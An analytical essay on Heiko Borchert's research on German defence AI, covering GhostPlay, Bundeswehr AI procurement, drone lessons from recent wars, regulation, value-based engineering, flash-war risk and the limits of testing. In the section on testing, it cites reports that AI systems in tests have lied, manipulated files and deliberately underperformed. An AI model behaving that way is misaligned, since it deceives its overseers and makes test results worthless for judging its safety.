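Borchert has a direct interest in the project. *Master and Servant* describes the observatory as "an integral element of GhostPlay" and lists his consultancy as a member of the consortium. The university's records also file the German study by Borchert and colleagues under the same project as *Free jazz on the battlefield*, a GhostPlay paper by Borchert, Brandlhuber and colleagues (2022). His consultancy also belongs to the consortium for a naval successor, GhostPlay@SEA, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

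### Four remedies

Borchert and colleagues want the ministry to set precise goals for AI, stating which of DARPA's three waves it needs for command, reconnaissance, strike and support, and by when. Planners could then identify gaps and start projects to fill them.

They also call for an industrial policy in which the Bundeswehr acts as a demanding first customer. This would give start-ups a reason to enter a market that private investors often avoid. The ministry and companies would also have to agree on how data is used, because the armed forces want unrestricted access to it and companies want to earn money from it.

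Their third proposal is for Germany to become a "framework nation" for defence AI, meaning a larger country that provides a base on which partners can build. Germany could offer computing infrastructure, AI-controlled opponents for testing plans, or a laboratory for the responsible use of AI. The laboratory would use value-based engineering, which builds ethical requirements into a design. This approach might avoid some of the ownership disputes that slow European projects, because partners would be using something that already exists.

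Finally, Germany needs a way to certify AI. The original manufacturer is responsible for a weapon as a whole, so it can resist another company's changes to the software. If a start-up improves how a missile recognises its target, for instance, the missile's maker is still responsible for any failure. They suggest testing such changes in a simulator first.

All the proposals except the one on industrial policy, three of the four, involve simulation, and GhostPlay's partners build simulators. The proposals may still be right, since nobody can test every software update with live missiles. But a ministry that follows this advice would need someone outside the consortium to check the simulator against real trials.

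### What Germany has bought since 2025

The defence ministry now has far more money. It puts its funds for 2026 at more than €108 billion, including €25.5 billion from a special fund for the armed forces (BMVg, 2025).

Uranos KI, which combines data from drones and ground sensors to watch NATO's eastern flank, was already among the projects in *Master and Servant*. Parliament's budget committee approved it on 3 December 2025, and it will go first to the German brigade in Lithuania (Defense News, 2025). The Bundeswehr ordered eight systems from two manufacturers and expects a first usable capability between 2026 and 2028 (Fitzmaurice, 2025, *Germany approves procurement projects, plans AI reconnaissance system*).

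The price is less certain. *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System*, from the small news site osna.fm, reports €55.8 million for Airbus and its partner Quantum Systems, and €80.4 million for Helsing, a Munich AI company. The committee's agenda, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 25. Sitzung*, confirms only that the contract exceeds €25 million. The project was earlier planned to cost around €80 million and be ready as early as 2026, according to heise online's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr*.

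The two suppliers will compete in trials for several years before the Bundeswehr chooses one for series production. Unnamed critics cited by osna.fm call this wasteful and also worry about bias, hacking and weak human oversight. Parallel trials cost more, but they let the army compare working systems before it depends on one.

Uranos KI still fits the 2023 diagnosis in one respect. The original plan included automatically sending target data to weapons, but the Bundeswehr presented its 2025 order as a reconnaissance network, the kind of AI that Borchert and his co-authors thought was easiest to justify in Germany.

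Other orders fit it less well. In November 2025 Helsing (2025) announced a contract, together with Saab, to put AI for electronic warfare on the Eurofighter. The company gave the value only as a "three-digit million Euro amount" and said installation would take three years. The lowest such amount, €100 million, would average about €33 million a year over that time, two-thirds of the 2023 estimate for all AI software. The comparison is rough because the contract also covers Saab's sensors.

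In February 2026 the budget committee approved the Bundeswehr's first attack drones. Helsing and Stark Defence, a Berlin start-up, won contracts worth €536 million in total, with options that could raise that into the billions, according to SpaceWar. Some politicians had objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark.

The drone order is hard to reconcile with the claim that Germany puts protection before striking power. Structural pacifism has two parts, a post-war identity that makes Germans wary of using force and a decision process that gives many people a veto. The order suggests that this identity now restrains buyers much less. It doesn't show that Germany has given up human control, since a person can still choose what an attack drone hits.

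Germany has also taken on a large software project alone. The joint fighter project at the centre of FCAS collapsed in June 2026 after a long dispute between Airbus and France's Dassault over who would lead. *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany then prepared a €580 million contract for Helsing to build a national "combat cloud", software that lets aircraft, drones and sensors share what they detect. In early November Helsing gave the procurement office the source code of the project's core software, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026).

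That handover matters for two of the four remedies. With the source code, the Bundeswehr can inspect the software and, if its contract allows, hire another company to change it, which would weaken manufacturers' control over later changes. The order also makes the Bundeswehr the kind of demanding first customer that *Master and Servant* called for. But a national cloud helps make Germany a framework nation only if partners want to join it.

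### What is still slow

Germany published a new military strategy in April 2026. In *A Claim to Lead, a Hesitation to Act* (2026), Roderich Kiesewetter, a retired colonel and Christian Democratic member of parliament, argues that the strategy describes AI and drones accurately but doesn't turn the description into action. He says it sets no concrete targets that parliament could check each year. The Bundeswehr is supposed to be able to defend Germany by 2029, yet AI-supported awareness of the whole battlefield won't be in place until 2035. He adds that certifying a drone takes 18 months.

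These complaints closely match what Borchert and his co-authors wrote about vague goals and certification. Kiesewetter also wants conscription and much faster rearmament, so he judges the strategy by a demanding standard. He blames politicians and the structure of the ministry and the armed forces, not the public, which he thinks has recognised the Russian threat and accepted the cost. If he is right, more money and public support won't be enough to speed up the adoption of AI.

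The search for software to help commanders shows the same slowness, though part of it is deliberate. In September 2026 the Bundeswehr was evaluating 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions, most of them from German companies, according to *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (The Straits Times, 2026). Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, the head of the Bundeswehr's cyber command, hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. In April he had ruled out Palantir's Maven for the time being. A European product would avoid relying on Palantir, but the prototype would arrive about two years after NATO bought Maven.

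## What does he conclude from recent wars about autonomy, ethics and regulation?

Borchert thinks recent wars have changed fighting less than drone videos suggest. He expects jamming to push armies towards machines that act on their own, and observes that governments relax their rules once at war. He worries less than many analysts about machines escalating a conflict by accident, but he bases this view on a kind of AI that no country had in service when he wrote.

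### What the drone videos left out

In *Beware the Hype*, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2021) compared four wars: the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, Syria, Libya, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They argued that drones mostly did existing military jobs, although many observers had called these wars revolutionary because of them. They also argued that the side with the better-connected force won.

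Azerbaijan published a stream of videos of its Turkish drones destroying Armenian equipment. These made Nagorno-Karabakh seem the best evidence for a drone revolution, but they left out much of what happened. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 crop dusters over the front as bait, so that Armenian air-defence crews would fire at them and reveal their positions. Armenia had kept three of its four S-300 air-defence systems at home, and about a quarter of the soldiers it called up reportedly never arrived. According to Russian reports, around 50 Turkish instructors, 90 advisers and 20 drone operators were on the Azerbaijani side. Azerbaijan also attacked in the order Western air forces had used for 30 years, blinding air defences first and then hunting ground forces. Even so, its casualties were about as high as Armenia's.

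Libya offers a rough comparison between drones with and without such support. Turkey sent engineers who improved its drones' software during the campaign. The United Arab Emirates, on the other side, flew Chinese drones without comparable engineering help and lost several. The drones, the pilots and the number of troops on the ground also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of support, but it does suggest that drones bought without support perform worse than videos of them imply.

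Electronic warfare was easy to overlook because it produces no pictures. Between 2015 and 2017 Ukraine lost about 100 drones to Russian jamming and false navigation signals. When Russia jammed Ukrainian army radios, soldiers switched to mobile phones, which Russian forces could locate and shell. Borchert and colleagues call the live broadcasting of combat "warstreaming" and think it distorts what analysts learn. The footage also overrepresents successful strikes, because a drone shot down early records none.

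Borchert and his co-authors found one real novelty, which they named "War as a Service". One government supplies another with a complete package of weapons, planners, operators and engineers, as Russia did for Syria and Turkey did for Azerbaijan. The customer gains a capable force quickly, but the supplier decides how it fights, so the customer may learn little.

Later research broadly supports the study on Nagorno-Karabakh. The Strategist's *Let's hold our horses on drawing lessons from war in Ukraine* quotes an analysis finding that drones were essential to Azerbaijan's victory, but that severe ground fighting was also needed. This still gives drones a larger role than the study's title suggests.

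The study came out in October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it has held up less well on the number of drones used in war. None of its four wars involved drones in large quantities, apart from loitering munitions, which circle and then dive onto a target. In Libya both sides had so few drones that they could fly only a limited number of missions. By June 2026 Ukrainian and Russian troops were launching thousands of drones a day at each other, according to Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. Drones used on this scale can change a war, even if a dozen of them would only make an old tactic cheaper.

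The point about connected systems has held up better. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, wants to join weapons and data into "one single living organism". The Amsterdam company Intelic has opened an office in Kyiv to connect drone systems that otherwise work separately (Deutsch and Biesemans, 2026, *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield*). Borchert and his co-authors had a stake in this conclusion, because their focus on drones, jamming and air defence came from GhostPlay, which was developing AI for the same kind of combat.

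### How jamming leads to autonomy

In his 2024 comparison of 25 countries, Borchert warned Western governments against copying Ukraine without asking why its methods work there. He said that privacy rules would prevent most EU and NATO states from pooling data as Ukraine does, and that the Western firms supplying much of the technology have more freedom in Ukraine than at home. Observers then credit the results to Ukrainian inventiveness and wonder why their own armies can't match them.

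He also saw that jamming makes human control harder to keep. If a remotely piloted drone loses its radio link, it can crash, turn back or carry on by itself. Turning back is the safest rule, and an army that cares most about control would choose it, but an enemy could then defeat every drone by jamming it. An army that is losing drones every day therefore has a strong reason to drop the rule.

Ukraine reportedly moved partway towards this with the drones of Operation Spider's Web in 2025. According to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*, AI-assisted coordination of the drones went from prototype to battlefield within a single campaign. But Hunder reports that pilots still flew most drones a year later. Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio interference cannot affect. The pilot stays in control, but the drone has less range and freedom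 of movement.

Ukraine also plans to leave more command decisions to humans than Borchert's prediction about machine autonomy might suggest. Tsvok's centre, founded in March 2026, is working towards a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command, but human commanders would still make them. Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues, and thinks the side with more data and a better understanding of it will have the advantage. Borchert would probably agree that understanding the data matters but doubt the rest, because a single network along a 1,200-kilometre front depends on communication links that jamming can disrupt.

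### Why governments want rules, and when they bend them

Borchert is sceptical of governments that present their support for military AI rules as purely ethical. He saw strategic motives behind most of the positions he compared in early 2024:

| Country | Position | Motive, in Borchert's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China and Russia | Favour global regulation | Restrain the United States while they catch up |
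| United States | May also want international rules | Prevent uses that would cause surprises on the battlefield |
| Netherlands | Runs a laboratory on the ethical, legal and social effects of defence AI | Help to shape international norms |
| Singapore | Published its own principles in 2019 | Strengthen its defence diplomacy |
| Estonia and Finland | Support responsible use but fear too much regulation | Protect technology development and business |

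India supported responsible use in principle but did not sign the call to action from a 2023 international summit on military AI. The entry on the United States became outdated fastest because policy changed under the second Trump administration.

These motives help predict who will keep a promise, but they don't show that a rule is bad. Rivals have often agreed on arms control because each wanted to limit the other. A rule that China supports in order to slow the United States could still protect civilians.

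Borchert also observes that war changes what governments accept. He cites an Israeli military spokesperson who said of the bombing of Gaza on 9 October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". When commanders accept less accuracy, they can use AI with less checking. Borchert concludes that the human in the loop, rather than the technology, lowers the threshold for using AI.

That assigns responsibility correctly but understates technology's role. Perry World House describes how two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, recommended targets on an unprecedented scale and raised concerns about bias and misidentification. If a staff of the same size receives ten times as many recommendations, it has a tenth of the time for each one. Commanders are responsible for accepting shorter reviews, but they would not have faced that choice without the software. Borchert leaves open whether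 wartime habits will last into peacetime, and suggests studying Ukraine because it also wants to join the EU.

Borchert expects authoritarian governments to face the same obstacles to innovation as democracies. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) agrees that institutions matter more than technology, but uses data on strikes by the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, to argue that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards deadlier choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. Both could be right, because a cautious bureaucracy may be slow to adopt a new kind of AI but quick to improve a weapon its soldiers use every day. Borchert advises watching how China, Iran and Russia learn from each other under sanctions, and whether Iran lets allied militias try out new AI before its own forces adopt it.

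### Building values into the machine

Value-based engineering is one of the remedies that Borchert and his colleagues recommend for Germany. The idea is that if people bend the rules in war, engineers might build some of those rules into the weapon beforehand. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) explains how this could work. *Innere Führung* is the Bundeswehr's moral code, which treats soldiers as citizens in uniform, who must refuse orders that violate the German constitution.

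Hofstetter and Verbovszky started from interviews with ten officers in 2022, a sample they call non-representative. The officers disagreed about what the code means in practice. One said "we win when we work at machine speed", which requires taking humans out, and added that this always horrifies people. A general expected some people to define ethical behaviour as winning. Engineers cannot program a value that officers describe in so many ways. Official checklists don't help much, because items such as transparency and technical robustness are ordinary qualities of good software.

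They therefore turn to IEEE 7000, a 2021 engineering standard. Developers first describe what the system will do, where, and whom it will affect. They then identify and rank the values at stake, and translate each value into requirements they can build and test. Respect for an enemy's dignity, for instance, might become a requirement that a drone break off its attack when soldiers raise their hands. The requirement would include a maximum error rate and a set of test scenes.

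The method forces people to be specific and leaves a record that an inspector can read. It can't guarantee that the drone will recognise raised hands in smoke. It also leaves open whether a human or the AI is in charge. Hofstetter and Verbovszky expect that in future "The AI is the commander", which goes well beyond the human-centric approach that Germany officially follows. A government in a desperate war could also change the requirements in a software update, so how well the coded values hold depends on how tightly updates are controlled. Yvonne Hofstetter, a founder and co-managing director of the company 21strategies, leads the value work in GhostPlay and so has a professional stake in the method.

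### Could machines start a flash war?

A "flash war" would be a conflict that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading programs react to each other and share prices collapse within minutes. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is the best-known writer on this danger.

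Borchert calls the idea wrong because it assumes that an AI will keep going in one direction whatever happens. He argues that third-wave AI would withdraw when the signals are confusing, or de-escalate when that would serve it better than pressing on.

Borchert's reply has several weaknesses. He includes good judgement about escalation in his definition of third-wave AI, but this doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. His source for the claim is a 2014 book by Hofstetter, so it cannot rest on tests of later systems. His argument also offers no reassurance about the weapons that armies have now.

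A flash crash can also happen when no single program is reckless. Suppose one side answers each attack with 1.2 times the force it received, and the other with 0.9 times. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so after ten exchanges it has more than doubled, although one side has held back every time. To make the fighting shrink, the restrained side would have to answer with less than about 0.83 times the force. Ten exchanges between governments might take weeks, which leaves time for a telephone call, but machines could complete them in seconds. A good third-wave system might detect the spiral and stop, but its commander would have to allow this while under attack.

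In a podcast with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and asks what an AI would have done. He argues that armed forces may not want to remove people like Petrov from such decisions, but they fear an opponent who decides faster. In Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026), Jennifer Kavanagh, the think tank's director of military analysis, calls this a slippery slope because the appeal of automation is so strong.

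Past accidents don't clearly favour either side. Better automation might have prevented Iran from shooting down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Humans were in the loop in both Patriot incidents, and automation contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing. Human approval does little to prevent escalation if the person doesn't understand the decision.

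### Surprising behaviour and how to test it

Borchert's best argument against the critics is that "emergent" behaviour can be useful. In August 2023 the journalist Eric Lipton reported that the pilotless Valkyrie had rolled unexpectedly in test flights, and that an officer monitoring them looked for differences between the simulation and the real aircraft. Lipton defined emergent behaviour as the drone acting "in a potentially harmful way". Borchert objects that the rolls helped the aircraft's sensors. Surprise is an old principle of war, and an army that treats every unexpected move as a fault will lose much of what AI can offer.

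Borchert is right that unexpected behaviour is not necessarily harmful. But the officer had to decide before knowing whether the aircraft's next surprise would be harmful, and one useful manoeuvre is little evidence of how often harmful ones will occur. Borchert partly accepts this, saying that developers must be able to explain and verify such behaviour before anyone certifies the system for military use.

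The verification condition is hard to meet. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 missions, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure, which only a simulator can provide. A series as long as GhostPlay's drone study, with 1.2 million runs, could lower that limit to about one in 400,000 if no run failed. The result would apply only to the terrain, weapons and enemy in the simulation, and a real enemy will look for situations that the developers left out.

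CNAS raises a problem that Borchert's condition doesn't address. In tests, AI systems have lied, manipulated files and deliberately performed below their ability. If a system behaves differently during tests, even a very long series of clean results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Armed forces are deploying AI before these problems are solved. In November 2026, hartpunkt's *Saab stellt eigenen KI-Agenten für zukünftige Kampfflugzeugsysteme vor* reported that Saab had already flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E fighter. The Pentagon has ordered its organisations to deploy new AI models within a month. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, this puts deployment far ahead of independent testing, and the office that does most of the checking has lost staff. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, also question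 whether the systems will work and ask who will be accountable for them.

### The case for binding limits

Supporters of a treaty don't want to leave these decisions to armed forces and their suppliers. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It wants states to ban those that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes human supervision and limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack.

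Its reasons are partly legal. A commander must judge whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether the expected harm is proportionate, which is hard without knowing what the weapon will strike or when. Human Rights Watch adds that if an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could all escape liability. The moral objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine, is that a calculation should not decide a person's death when no human has considered that person.

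The first of the proposed bans is close to Borchert's condition, since he also wants behaviour that people can explain. But his condition would allow a weapon that targets people if it passed the tests, while the Red Cross would ban it.

He has practical doubts about regulation. Third-wave AI needs less data, so restricting data would do little to contain it. Governments could restrict computing power, but better mathematics reduces how much a system needs. He expects such systems to spread slowly because they are difficult to build, but to be hard to control once they have spread. These arguments concern keeping technology from rivals, though. A treaty restricting how the technology is used could work even if every country had it, as the ban on blinding laser weapons does.

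A stronger objection follows from his remark that AI is software and mostly imperceptible. An inspector examining a drone's wreckage may be unable to tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so a state could break a rule requiring human control with little risk of being caught. Limits on where and how long a weapon operates, and what it attacks, are easier to check because witnesses and satellites can often see a strike on a city.
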